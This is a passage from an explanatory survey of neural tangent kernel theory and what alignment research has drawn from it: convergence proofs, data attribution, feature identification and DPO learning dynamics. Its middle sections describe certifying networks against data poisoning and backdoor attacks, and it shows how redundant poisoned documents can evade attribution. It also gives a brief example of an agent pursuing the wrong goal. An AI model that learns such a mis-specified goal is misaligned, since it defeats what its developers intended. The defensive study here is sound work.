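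A network and its kernel may behave differently even when their average errors are similar. In *Kernel Reboot*, Mallak, Maalouf and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to reproduce single photographs from pixel coordinates. In one test they hid a round patch in a picture of flowers and had a network and its infinite-width kernel fill it in. The kernel's squared error in the patch was about half the network's, but the kernel produced a blur, while the network produced something like flowers and preserved more edges and texture. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the network trained for only 1,000 steps and the kernel solution assumes unlimited training.

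### Whether the optimizer is to blame

Luke Sernau of Google DeepMind offers a different explanation for the kernels' poor results in *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024). He argues that infinite networks don't need to learn features, and that their kernels do badly at least partly because they imitate plain SGD rather than Adam, the kind of optimizer that most modern networks use.

Sernau's argument about features begins with a theorem that, in an infinite layer containing every possible neuron, changes to the output weights can reproduce the effect of any movement of neurons during training. Suppose training would move neurons so that twice as many respond to wheels. Leaving the neurons in place and doubling the output weights of those that already respond to wheels would have the same effect.

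However, the theorem is about what an infinite layer can represent, and the output weights required can be enormous. Suppose each neuron has 100 input weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, and training would add 1 to each of them. To imitate this change, the output layer would have to rely on neurons whose input weights lie about ten standard deviations out in one direction, and multiply their output weights by something like $10^{21}$. A real layer with a million neurons would almost certainly contain no such neurons. The separation theorems for random features describe the same obstacle more generally.

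Sernau then built a kernel method that imitates Adam. Adam keeps a separate record of past squared gradients for every weight, which would need infinite memory in an infinite layer, so Sernau's version averages this record over the neurons. The resulting predictor is

$$f(x)=-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}c_i\,K(x,x_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x_i)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $c_i$ adjusts the contribution of example $i$ for momentum and step size. Here $K$ contains only the part of the NTK that comes from the output weights.

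The experiment used a six-layer transformer trained on web text for 40,000 steps. Between its attention operations, a transformer has small fully connected networks, and Sernau tried four versions of these:

- the ordinary version, in which all weights train;
- a version with a frozen first layer, which can't learn features;
- a standard kernel version of the same width;
- the new Adam-like kernel version.

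The standard kernel did worse than the frozen version. Neither learns features in these blocks, so something else must explain the difference, plausibly the optimizer. The Adam-like kernel closely matched the frozen version at many widths.

The abstract reports that the new models "erase this performance gap", but they closed only the gap with the frozen network. Sernau expects them to match the ordinary network at infinite width, but leaves testing this to future work. The experiment was also small, and Sernau calls it cursory.

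Better optimizers may not be able to close the whole gap, because the new predictor is still a weighted sum of fixed similarity scores. It therefore has the same limitation as kernel regression on the staircase function: an optimizer can choose better coefficients, but it can't adapt the scores to the inputs that matter. With 100 inputs and $P$ examples, no choice of coefficients can reduce the squared error on a typical product of three inputs by more than a fraction $P/161{,}700$.

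### Whether lazy networks have features after all

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, dispute the claim that lazy networks learn no features. They argue that a hidden layer as a whole still moves substantially even when each neuron hardly moves. They offer a proof that the inner product of the layer's responses to two inputs changes during training, even at infinite width. They also point out that Yang and Hu's language experiment used a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity.

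To test the claim, they trained a two-layer ReLU network on part of a standard text collection and measured the last hidden layer's movement.

| Movement of the last hidden layer | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer (length of the change) | 4.90 | 10.56 |
| Neuron that moved most | 0.096 | 0.138 |

The layer as a whole clearly moved, but the largest movement of any single neuron was also greater in the wider network. The kernel theory predicts that this movement should shrink by a factor of about 1.7. The argument requires single neurons to move less as the layer widens, and the experiment doesn't show this.

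The kernel theory, too, predicts that the layer as a whole moves, because the small movements of many neurons add up. Yang and Hu's claim is about the feature kernel, which is the inner product divided by the width. The feature kernel can stay fixed in the limit even if the inner product changes, so the proof by St-Arnaud and colleagues doesn't contradict the claim.

Their criticism of the earlier experiment is partly justified, because a nonlinear network with two hidden layers responds similarly to different words before training. But with Word2Vec's inputs, that similarity is the same at infinite width for every pair of words, related or not. St-Arnaud and colleagues measured how far the layer moved, so their results don't show whether its responses had become useful for another task.

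### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

The kernel picture is more promising for *fine-tuning*, the further training of a model that has already learned from a large dataset. Such a model often needs only a small change in its weights to do a new task, which favours what Chizat and colleagues call lazy training. Its empirical NTK is also no longer a random kernel, because the model's gradients depend on the features it learned in pretraining.

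Malladi and colleagues extended NTK theory to the fine-tuning of language models in 2023. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and makes the fine-tuning lazy on purpose. It adds a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights $\theta_0$, so that training minimizes something of the form

$$L(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2 .$$

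Unlike ordinary weight decay, this penalty regularizes the model in the same way as $\lambda$ in kernel regression. It keeps the model close to its linear approximation, so properties of the kernel can help predict how well different fine-tuning choices will work. This is useful for designing a predictable method, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning without the penalty is lazy.

*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) tracked the NTK during more ordinary fine-tuning, in which Llama3-8B-Instruct, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, learned to judge the sentiment of financial texts. The cosine similarity between the initial kernel and later ones stayed at about 0.998 to 0.999 for up to 50 epochs. This held for two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten and for batches of 1 and 32 examples. At ten times the higher rate, which the paper describes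 as unrealistic, training broke down.

That is very little movement, but cosine similarity can miss changes that matter. Suppose a kernel has two patterns, with eigenvalues 40 and 1, which is about the ratio Jacot and colleagues found between the two largest eigenvalues for handwritten digits. If training raises the smaller eigenvalue to 3, the model learns the second pattern three times as fast, but the cosine similarity between the old and new kernels is 0.9988. If an unwanted behaviour depended on such a weak pattern, the cosine similarity might barely change. A stronger test would compare the fine-tuned model's outputs with the kernel's predictions on individual inputs.

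The Llama result also concerns a single narrow task with a fixed set of texts. Developers train language models with reinforcement learning too, and there a model usually learns from its own outputs. Its training examples then change as the model changes, so the closed formula for a fixed training set no longer applies. The kernel might still change little, but the measurements on financial texts can't show whether it does.

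There is strong evidence that the starting kernel poorly describes networks trained from random weights on a large dataset with the usual settings. These networks improve more with additional data than the starting kernel does, and a kernel taken later in training works much better. A nearly fixed kernel is a more realistic approximation for some kinds of fine-tuning, but researchers have to measure that kernel in the pretrained model because no formula gives it in advance. If pretraining has produced an unwanted feature, the kernel may help predict how fine-tuning will use it, but it doesn't explain why the feature formed.

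## Guarantees that kernel theory has delivered

The kernel describes trained networks imperfectly, but it is simple enough to prove things about. Theorists have used it to show that gradient descent fits a network's training data, and that a limited amount of tampering with the data can't change a prediction. They have also used it to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained network. Some of these results apply only to networks that nobody could build.

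### Fitting the training data

Jacot and colleagues had shown that infinitely wide networks fit their data. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved it for a finite width. Their network has one hidden layer of $H$ ReLU neurons and the output factor $1/\sqrt H$. The output weights are $+1$ or $-1$ at random and stay fixed, while the hidden layer trains on the squared loss. The $n$ training inputs all have length one, no two of them are parallel, and the labels are bounded. If

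$$H\;\ge\;c\,\frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4\,\delta^3}$$

for some constant $c$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random starting weights, the outputs $f(t)$ on the training inputs approach the labels $y$ at least this fast under gradient flow:

$$\lVert f(t)-y\rVert^2\;\le\;e^{-\lambda_0 t}\,\lVert f(0)-y\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix for the hidden layer. It is positive if no two inputs are parallel. Du and colleagues also proved a version for gradient descent with small steps and another for training both layers.

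The sixth power comes from comparing two distances. The kernel stays close enough to its starting value if no neuron's weights move farther than about $\delta\lambda_0/n^2$. The proof shows that each neuron's weights move at most about $n/(\lambda_0\sqrt{\delta H})$, which shrinks as the width $H$ grows. This movement is within the limit when $\sqrt H$ exceeds $n^3/(\lambda_0^2\,\delta^{3/2})$, and squaring this condition gives the bound.

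For 1,000 examples, $n^6$ is $10^{18}$. With inputs of length one, $\lambda_0$ can't exceed 1/2, so dividing by $\lambda_0^4$ multiplies the width by at least 16, and requiring a 90 per cent chance of success multiplies it by another 1,000. Even if $c=1$, the theorem therefore requires at least $1.6\times10^{22}$ neurons, more than the number of molecules in half a litre of air. Du and colleagues trained such networks on 1,000 examples, at widths that fit on a computer. The wider networks converged faster and their weights moved less, as the theory predicts. The theorem thus requires far more neurons than these experiments needed, and Du and colleagues expected that better proofs would reduce the number.

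By 2020 other theorists had reduced the required width from $n^6$ to $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) reached widths that grow linearly with $n$ for deep ReLU networks. Ignoring constants, the requirement for 1,000 examples fell from $10^{18}$ neurons to a million and then to a thousand, though the theorems have different assumptions and aren't strictly comparable. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, needed even less width for classification with one hidden layer. Their width grows only as a power of $\log n$, and $\log n$ is about 7 for 1,000 examples and 14 for a million.

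Ji and Telgarsky also bound the error on new examples from the same source as the training data. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% takes on the order of 10,000 training examples and 100 steps of gradient descent, ignoring logarithms and constants. One of those constants depends on how widely the limiting kernel separates the two classes, so the guarantee is strong only when the kernel already suits the task. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that deep ReLU networks can generalize at least about as well as gradient methods with kernels. These results only guarantee a low average error, and a proof that training converges guarantees less than that.

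In an experiment by Du and colleagues, the training error fell even though the labels were random numbers. They also point out that training only the output weights instead of the hidden layer can reach zero training error too, but produces a different function. A proof that the training error vanishes applies to both functions, so it can't show how either behaves on other inputs. The proof also doesn't help if someone has falsified the training labels, because the network will fit those too.

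### Certifying predictions against poisoned data

Changing training data to make a model fail is called *data poisoning*. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that 60 dollars would have been enough to poison several widely used datasets collected from the web. They wanted to prove that a prediction would stay the same no matter which labels an attacker falsified, up to a set number.

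This is harder than proving that a finished network resists altered inputs, because each choice of false labels leads to a different trained network. The kernel limit helps by replacing training with a problem that has a known solution. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the NTK of the chosen architecture for every pair of inputs. The kernel doesn't depend on the labels, so false labels leave it unchanged.
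2. Replace the network with a *support vector machine*, an older kernel classifier. It decides between two classes by the sign of $\sum_i y_i\alpha_iK(x_i,x)$, where the weights $\alpha_i$ lie between 0 and a limit $C$. For a suitable loss, training an infinitely wide network gives exactly this classifier.
3. Replace the instruction "train on these labels" with the equations that the optimal weights must satisfy. Because the training problem is convex, any weights that satisfy the equations are a correct result of training.
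4. Let a solver choose the false labels and the weights together, so as to push the prediction as far as possible towards the other class. This is a *mixed-integer linear program*, in which some variables are yes-or-no choices and everything else is linear.

If the solver's worst case has the same sign as the original prediction, no permitted set of false labels can change that prediction. Otherwise, at least one set can. The steps involve no approximation, so the certificate is exact for the infinitely wide network.

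If $C is small enough, every $\alpha_i$ equals $C$, and the classifier is a vote in which each labelled example is weighted by its similarity to the test point. Suppose four examples with similarities 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 have the label $+1$, and one with similarity 0.3 has the label $-1$. The vote is 1.9 in favour of $+1$. Falsifying the label of an example with similarity 0.6, the highest here, lowers the vote by 1.2 to 0.7, so no single false label can change the prediction. Falsifying the label of the other example with similarity 0.6 as well lowers the vote to $-0.5$, which changes the prediction. With larger $C$, changing labels also changes the weights, and the solver has to account for this.

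*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) had applied the same method earlier that year to attackers who alter the inputs instead of the labels. Altering the inputs changes the kernel by a limited amount. If the attacker can change each number in $x_i$ by at most $\delta$ and can't touch $x_j$, then the inner product $x_i\cdot x_j$ changes by at most $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute values in $x_j$. Limits like this give a lowest and a highest possible value for every entry of the kernel matrix. The solver can then set each entry separately within its range, even in combinations that no real attack could produce. As a result, no attack of the kind considered can change a certified prediction, but some safe predictions may go uncertified. Comparison with actual attacks showed that the certificate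 was nearly tight for small alterations and looser for large ones. The method also covers *backdoor attacks*, in which the attacker alters the test input as well.

Both groups tested graph neural networks, which classify each node of a graph from its own features and those of its neighbours. Such tasks suit the method because only a few nodes have labels. One dataset, Cora-ML, consists of scientific papers linked by citations. In its two-class version, Sabanayagam and colleagues used 20 labelled papers, so an attacker who controls 5 per cent of the labels can falsify one.

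With one false label, the best architecture had a certified accuracy of 79.1 per cent, the share of test papers that it classified correctly and would provably still classify correctly under the attack. Another graph network reached 52.8 per cent, and a fully connected network, which ignores the citations, reached only 22.7 per cent. With four false labels out of 20, no prediction of any architecture could be certified. On Citeseer, a citation dataset with six classes and 120 labels, a standard graph network had an accuracy of 66 per cent without an attack. Its certified accuracy was 10.7 per cent with one false label and zero with two. Because the certificate is exact, these low figures reflect real weakness in the infinitely wide classifiers rather than a loose proof.

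Those figures are for an attacker who can pick a different set of false labels for each test paper. In practice a developer trains once, so the attacker has to use one set for all the test papers. For this case Sabanayagam and colleagues computed how many of 50 test predictions one set can change. With four false labels in the two-class version of Cora-ML, more than 40 per cent of the predictions provably stayed the same for all the graph networks they plotted. That share includes predictions that were wrong to begin with, since the certificate shows only that they don't change.

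### How far the certificates reach

The solver's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables, and the label certificate needs three of these variables per label. With all seven classes of Cora-ML, the exact certificate took too long to compute. A looser version took about 20 minutes per test paper on average, and up to six hours in rare cases. Cora-ML has 2,810 papers, which is about the largest graph size Sabanayagam and colleagues say they can handle.

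*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) describes the exact method as practical only for two classes and 20 to 40 labels. The paper's method, which divides the labels into parts, handles graphs several orders of magnitude larger. On the two-class version of Cora-ML, it comes close to the exact certificate at 5 per cent false labels and does better at 10 per cent. This is possible because it certifies a different classifier, which may be more robust.

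Dividing the training data can guarantee that a few false labels won't change a prediction, without any theory of training. Suppose 15 networks each train on their own share of the labels and then vote 11 to 4. Each false label can affect only one network, so three false labels can at worst change the vote to 8 to 7, and the prediction stays the same. This argument holds for networks of any width, trained in any way, so a poisoning guarantee doesn't require the kernel. The kernel has the advantage of certifying a single network of a chosen architecture, which lets researchers compare designs.

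Even that network is infinitely wide. All the published accuracies come from support vector machines with the matching kernels. For a finite network of width $H$, the proofs show that its output differs from the support vector machine's by at most a constant times $\ln H/\sqrt H$, with a probability that approaches one as the width grows. Certifying a real network would require showing that this difference is smaller than the margin by which the prediction survives the worst attack. For a margin of 0.05, a width of about 46,000 is enough if the constant is 1, but if it is 100, the network needs about two billion neurons per layer. Sabanayagam and colleagues say that nobody has worked out the constants, so the bound can't be computed for a given network. The certificate also describes an architecture and a dataset rather than one trained set of weights. Training with the usual settings often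 leaves the regime in which the bound applies, as the comparisons of networks with their kernels showed.

### Removing chosen training data

A developer may learn only after training that some examples should not have been used, for instance because they contain private information. Retraining without them solves the problem but can take a lot of compute. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, try to compute directly how the weights would have differed without those examples.

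They start from a network that was pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned, and replace it with its linear approximation around the pretrained weights. In the linear model, formulas give the final weights both with and without the unwanted examples, so one can subtract one from the other. For a single unwanted example $x_f$ with label $y_f$, and outputs that start at zero, the corrected weights are

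$$w-\frac{y_f-\hat f(x_f)}{\lVert Pg_f\rVert^2}\,Pg_f .$$

Here $g_f$ is the gradient of the output on $x_f$, and $P$ removes the part of $g_f$ that is a linear combination of the remaining examples' gradients. The number $\hat f(x_f)$ is the output on $x_f$ that training without that example would have given.

The two training inputs in the earlier kernel example have labels 2 and 0. If the second is removed, the correction leaves the output on the first input at 2, raises the output on the removed input from 0 to 1, and raises the output on the test point from 1.0 to 1.5. Training the linear model on the first input alone gives exactly the same outputs.

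The correction is approximate for a real network. Golatkar and colleagues found that it didn't line up with the weights SGD had learned, so they added a geometric adjustment. They then added random noise to the weights to cover the remaining errors. More noise hides more of the removed data but also raises the error on new images.

They also bound how much an attacker can still find out about the removed examples, measured as mutual information. For any network, an attacker who sees only the outputs can't learn more than one who sees all the weights. The computable bound for outputs is weaker, because it assumes that the outputs are nearly linear in the weights over the range of the noise. It also averages over random starts and over the choice of removed data, so it isn't a guarantee about any one person's photograph. The main limitation is that computing it requires the weights of a network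 retrained without the examples. That is fine for testing the method, but a developer who already has the retrained network can use that network instead.

Golatkar and colleagues fine-tuned two convolutional networks, one an 18-layer residual network, on 500 small images, then corrected the networks to remove the influence of 25 of the images. As in the deliberately lazy fine-tuning described earlier, a penalty pulled the weights towards their pretrained values. An attack for detecting whether an image was in the training set did about as well on the corrected networks as on networks retrained without those 25 images. An earlier method needed so much noise that it damaged performance on the remaining images.

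The matrix $P$ is the main obstacle to larger models. Computed naively, it needs memory proportional to the square of the product of the number of images and the number of classes. For the 475 remaining images in five classes, it has under six million entries, but for all 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 it would have $2.5\times10^{11}$, which take up about a terabyte. Golatkar and colleagues say the method isn't yet ready for production.

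Another option is to use the linear model itself. *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal* (2023) takes this approach with transformers. The linear formulas then describe the actual model, and if the loss is convex, one can use existing methods of *certified removal*, which come with a proof for convex problems. However, the model can't learn new features during fine-tuning, and it keeps any unwanted features from pretraining.

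The table compares the original results.

| | Property | Assumption on width | Largest test | Does the proof cover the finite network in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence (Du and colleagues) | Training error goes to zero | Above a bound that grows like $n^6$ | One hidden layer, 1,000 artificial examples | Yes, but only at widths that nobody can build |
| Poisoning certificates (Gosch and colleagues; Sabanayagam and colleagues) | No permitted tampering changes a prediction | Infinite | Kernels of graph networks, 4,660 nodes with 20 labels | No, only the limit; the width at which it would carry over is unknown |
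| Data removal (Golatkar and colleagues) | The network keeps little information about the removed examples | None, but the network must stay near its linear approximation | 18-layer residual network, 500 images | Partly: the general inequality does, but the correction is exact only for the linear model |

### What a guarantee about goals would need

The label certificate requires that $f_{\tilde y}(x)$, the output at $x$ of the classifier trained on labels $\tilde y$, have the same sign as $f_y(x)$ for every $\tilde y$ that differs from $y$ in at most $k$ places. A guarantee about a model's goals would first need an equally precise definition of the property to be guaranteed.

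In the coin game, one can partly specify the intended goal. Let $c(x)$ be $+1$ if the coin in level $x$ is on the right and $-1$ if it is on the left. Because the game's designer knows where the coin is, one could require that $c(x)f(x)>0$ for every level in a stated set. But the formula describes only where the agent goes, not which goal it is pursuing. An agent that heads for anything yellow would pass if the coin were the only yellow object in those levels. Ruling this out requires adding levels with other yellow objects, so one has to think of the wrong goal beforehand.

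The proof would also have to cover every input in the set. With 20 labels, there are only 211 ways to falsify two or fewer, and none of them changes the kernel. But changing the level changes its kernel values, so a proof would need bounds on those values like those of Gosch and colleagues, which become loose when the changes are large, such as moving the coin to the other end of the level.

The certificates can replace training with a set of equations because the kernel is fixed and the training problem is convex. For a network that learns features, the corresponding equations only require the gradient to be zero. Many different networks satisfy them, perhaps including one that seeks the coin and one that runs to the end of the level, and the equations don't determine which of them training will reach.

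## What alignment research took from the theory

Poisoning certificates depend on the theorem that an infinitely wide network's kernel stays fixed during training. Most of what alignment research has taken from the theory needs only the empirical NTK, the inner product of a network's gradients at two inputs, which gives the effect of one small gradient step at any width. But without a fixed kernel there is no formula for the network at the end of training, so the evidence for these uses has to come from experiments.

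### Looking for learned features

In 2022, Jennifer Lin hoped that finite-width theory would give interpretability researchers better units than single neurons. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025), she tried a simpler idea, comparing the top eigenvectors of trained models' empirical NTKs with features she could specify independently.

An eigenvector of the kernel matrix assigns a number to each input. A feature such as "the next word is a noun" also assigns each input a number, 1 if the input has the feature and 0 if not, so researchers can compare the two directly. The sum $\sum_i\psi(x_i)K(x_i,x)$ gives an eigenvector $\psi$'s score for a new input $x$. Lin often computed the kernel from the gradients for only one layer's weights, which helps show where in the model a feature belongs.

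Her first test was addition modulo 29. A network with 512 hidden neurons trained on 70 per cent of the 841 possible pairs of numbers. In the trigonometric method that such networks learn, the hidden layer uses waves in the two inputs, $a$ and $b$, such as $\cos(2\pi ka/29)$ and $\cos(2\pi kb/29)$, and the output layer uses waves in $a+b$ and $a-b$. Each of these four families has 28 waves, a sine and a cosine for each of 14 frequencies.

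The kernel's largest eigenvalues formed two groups of 56, each followed by a sharp drop. Since 56 is twice 28, each group has room for exactly two families. To measure the match, Lin took perpendicular unit vectors $u_i$ that span a group and $v_j$ that span a family, and added up their squared inner products:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{56}\sum_{j=1}^{28}(u_i\cdot v_j)^2 .$$

The sum is 28 if the group contains the whole family, and about $56\times28/841\approx1.9$ if the group is random. The first group scored 27.54 with the waves in $a$, and the second scored 26.53 with the waves in $a+b$.

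The second group is better evidence of learning. Its match with the sum waves was small before training and rose smoothly, fastest at about the time the network suddenly began to get unseen pairs right. The first group already matched its waves before training because of the design of the network and the data. The network receives numbers in the same form as Word2Vec receives words, so its initial kernel treats them all alike, and waves are the natural eigenvectors of such a kernel.

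Lin then tested a one-layer transformer, which uses only a few frequencies, and these differ between training runs. The main run used two, and the top eigenvectors for individual layers scored between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4. Four more runs gave weaker matches. In one of them, which reached 92 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs, one set of eigenvectors scored only 2.3 out of 6 with its best family. The number of eigenvectors to compare also depended on the number of frequencies, which has to be found first by other means.

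The most realistic test used Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 270 million parameters. Lin collected 1,024 short passages from a set of simple children's stories and used a program to label the grammatical features of the word the model predicted next. She computed 25 eigenvectors for each of the 18 layers, then used half of the passages to choose the best one for each feature and the other half to score it. Her score, the AUROC, is the chance that a random passage with the feature ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, she did the same with principal component analysis (PCA) of the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each passage.

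| Feature of the predicted word | Best eigenvector of the kernel | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitive verb | 0.9995 | 0.983 |
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Determiner ("the", "my") | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The eigenvectors performed best on 13 of the 14 features, and on 49 of 55 with three more samples of passages included. Lin did not compare them with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that learns a large dictionary of features, because her 65,000 tokens of text were probably too few to train one.

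Her formulas suggest why the kernel might do better than PCA. For the weights of a single layer, the kernel is roughly a product of two similarities,

$$K(x,x')\approx\big(h(x)\cdot h(x')\big)\,\big(g(x)\cdot g(x')\big),$$

where $h$ holds the activations that enter the layer and $g$ holds the derivatives of the model's output with respect to what the layer produces. PCA uses only activations, while the second factor adds how the rest of the model uses them. However, the comparison also changed something else. The PCA used the residual stream, but the activations in the kernel came from the hidden neurons inside each layer. Running PCA on those neurons would help to separate the two explanations.

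Lin says her models are not in the lazy regime, so the infinite-width theorem doesn't explain her results. The results are also correlations, because she has not shown that changing a model along an eigenvector would change its behaviour. Grammar is easy to test because software can label it. Nobody has labels for an unwanted goal, so a person would have to recognize it from the inputs that score highest on some eigenvector. This worked for the infinitive, where the top 20 passages all ended just before a verb, with phrases such as "started to" and "didn't". Lin hopes that following eigenvectors during training could eventually show when a model acquires a feature.

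### Tracing an output to its training data

When a model produces something harmful, its developer may want to know which training examples were responsible. The most reliable way to find out is to retrain the model on many random parts of the data and see how the output changes, but this can take tens of thousands of training runs. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, use a linear approximation in place of most of them. The kernel theory expands a network around its starting weights, whereas TRAK expands it around its *final* weights $\theta^\star$, after the network has learned its features. The method has five steps:

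1. Replace the network's output with its first-order Taylor expansion around $\theta^\star$. For a classifier, the output in question is the log-odds of the correct class. Training then becomes logistic regression, with each example's gradient as its input.
2. Multiply every gradient by the same random matrix to get a much shorter vector $\phi$. This hardly changes the inner products between gradients.
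3. Estimate how much training example $i$ contributed to the output on an input $z$ as $\tau_i=\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$. The matrix $\Phi$ holds the short vectors of all training examples, and $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer on example $i$.
4. Average over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, because networks with different random starts can behave differently.
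5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount and set the smallest ones to zero, since an output usually depends on only a few examples.

Suppose the short vectors for three training examples are the single numbers 2, 1 and −1, and the network gives their correct answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Let the vector for $z$ be 1.5. Then $\Phi^\top\Phi=4+1+1=6$, and the three scores are 0.05, 0.10 and −0.125. The first example has the largest gradient but contributes least, because the network already gives its correct answer a probability of 0.9. The third lowers the log-odds of the correct answer on $z$. If the last step moves each score toward zero by 0.06, stopping at zero, the scores become 0, 0.04 and −0.065.

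To test the scores, Park and colleagues trained five networks on each of 100 random halves of a dataset. They predicted the output for each half by adding up the scores of its examples, then measured how closely the ranking of the predictions matched that of the actual outputs. On CIFAR-10 and on a task in which the language model BERT judges whether a sentence answers a question, TRAK could match the best retraining method while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. Methods based on influence functions, an older approximation that works well for linear models, did much worse. They compared TRAK only with methods from 2023 or earlier, not with those of 2025 and 2026. The largest language model they studied has 300 million parameters.

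TRAK assumes only that the trained network would respond to a change in its training data roughly as the linear model does, and it doesn't use an infinite-width limit. The method of Golatkar and colleagues for removing data makes the same assumption. Retraining the network on the changed data tests this assumption directly, which is better support than a theorem about infinitely wide networks that nobody can build.

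Neither TRAK nor the test is well suited to cases where any one of a few examples is enough to cause a behaviour. If any one of five poisoned documents can cause it, removing just one changes nothing, so adding up their separate effects misses the cause. A random half of the data leaves out all five only one time in 32, so the test would rarely reveal the mistake. TRAK's linear approximation also keeps the trained network's features fixed, so it can't estimate what the network would have learned without the examples that caused a feature to form.

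### Why preference training can lower both probabilities

Developers often fine-tune a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the model to increase the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's, relative to the same ratio in a reference model. If the preferred answer falls from 10 to 5 per cent and the rejected one from 2 to 0.2 per cent, the ratio rises from 5 to 25, which lowers the DPO loss. In practice, both probabilities often fall. Ren and Sutherland (2024) asked where the lost probability goes in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

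A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities in proportion to their exponentials. Suppose the model takes one training step on a prompt $x_u$. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the log-probabilities on another prompt $x_o$ change by

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\;\mathcal A(x_o)\;\mathcal K(x_o,x_u)\;\mathcal G(x_u,y_u).$$

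The factor $\mathcal G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits and determines which tokens the step pushes up or down and how hard. $\mathcal K$ is the empirical NTK of the logits, which determines how much of this push carries over to $x_o$. $\mathcal A$ turns changes in the logits into changes in log-probabilities and keeps the probabilities summing to one. The approximation holds at any width, with an error of order $\eta^2$. For longer answers, Ren and Sutherland add up the effects of all the tokens and treat the earlier part of the answer as part of the input.

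Because probabilities must add up to one, pushing one answer down affects all the others. Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, each one token long, and the kernel leaves each push unchanged. The model gives the most likely answer a probability of 80 per cent, the preferred answer 10, another answer 8 and the rejected answer 2. A downward push of size one on the rejected answer lowers its logit by 0.98. It also raises every other answer's logit by that answer's probability, which is 0.80 for the most likely answer but only 0.10 for the preferred one. The table gives the probabilities after this step and after two others, in per cent.

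| Answer | Before | Downward push only | Equal pushes up and down | Upward push at one fifth of the strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's favourite | 80.0 | 89.7 | 69.0 | 87.1 |
| Preferred | 10.0 | 5.6 | 23.5 | 7.6 |
| Other | 8.0 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| Rejected | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The downward push lowers the rejected answer by less than 2 points, but the favourite gains almost 10, mostly from the preferred answer and the other one. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove that in logistic regression such a push always lowers the probability of the rejected answer and raises that of the most likely remaining answer. The effect is stronger when the rejected answer is already unlikely and when the model strongly favours one answer. Both conditions are common when DPO uses answers that people or other models wrote earlier.

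DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, which can cancel the effect, as the table shows. If both pushes reach the same logits with equal strength, the preferred answer rises to 23.5 per cent. It falls only if the downward push is sufficiently stronger. This can't happen with two one-token answers to the same prompt, because they share a kernel. But longer answers differ in the text before each token, so the kernel can transmit the two pushes with different strengths. The upward push also weakens as the preferred token's probability nears 1, while the push against an unlikely token stays strong. The simplified formula for DPO's $\mathcal G$ in Ren and Sutherland's main argument leaves out this last difference. The squeezing effect therefore explains how the preferred answer can lose probability, but the formula alone doesn't show that this has to happen.

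Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probabilities of various answers to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the preferred answers, the rejected ones and rephrased versions of both all became less likely, though the rejected answers fell faster. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the model's most likely tokens rose from −113 to −63. This rise may help explain why some models start to repeat phrases after preference training.

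This explanation led Ren and Sutherland to an odd remedy. Before DPO, they trained the model to imitate the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so that DPO would no longer lower the probability of text that was already very unlikely. At that stage the model was slightly worse than one trained the usual way. After four epochs of DPO, however, ChatGPT favoured its answers over the usual model's in 69 per cent of comparisons and Claude in 60 per cent. After six epochs the figures were 67 and 54 per cent.

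They use the same formula to suggest a cause of some hallucinations. When a model is trained to give an answer to one question, the kernel also makes that answer somewhat more likely for other questions. In their experiments, training on the preferred answers made the model more likely to answer a question with text that belonged to a different one.

The formula covers one training step, so explaining a whole run with it also requires the kernel to change slowly. Ren and Sutherland say that a constant kernel may be too strong an assumption for language models, but they consider a slowly changing one reasonable. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), they also confirmed that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

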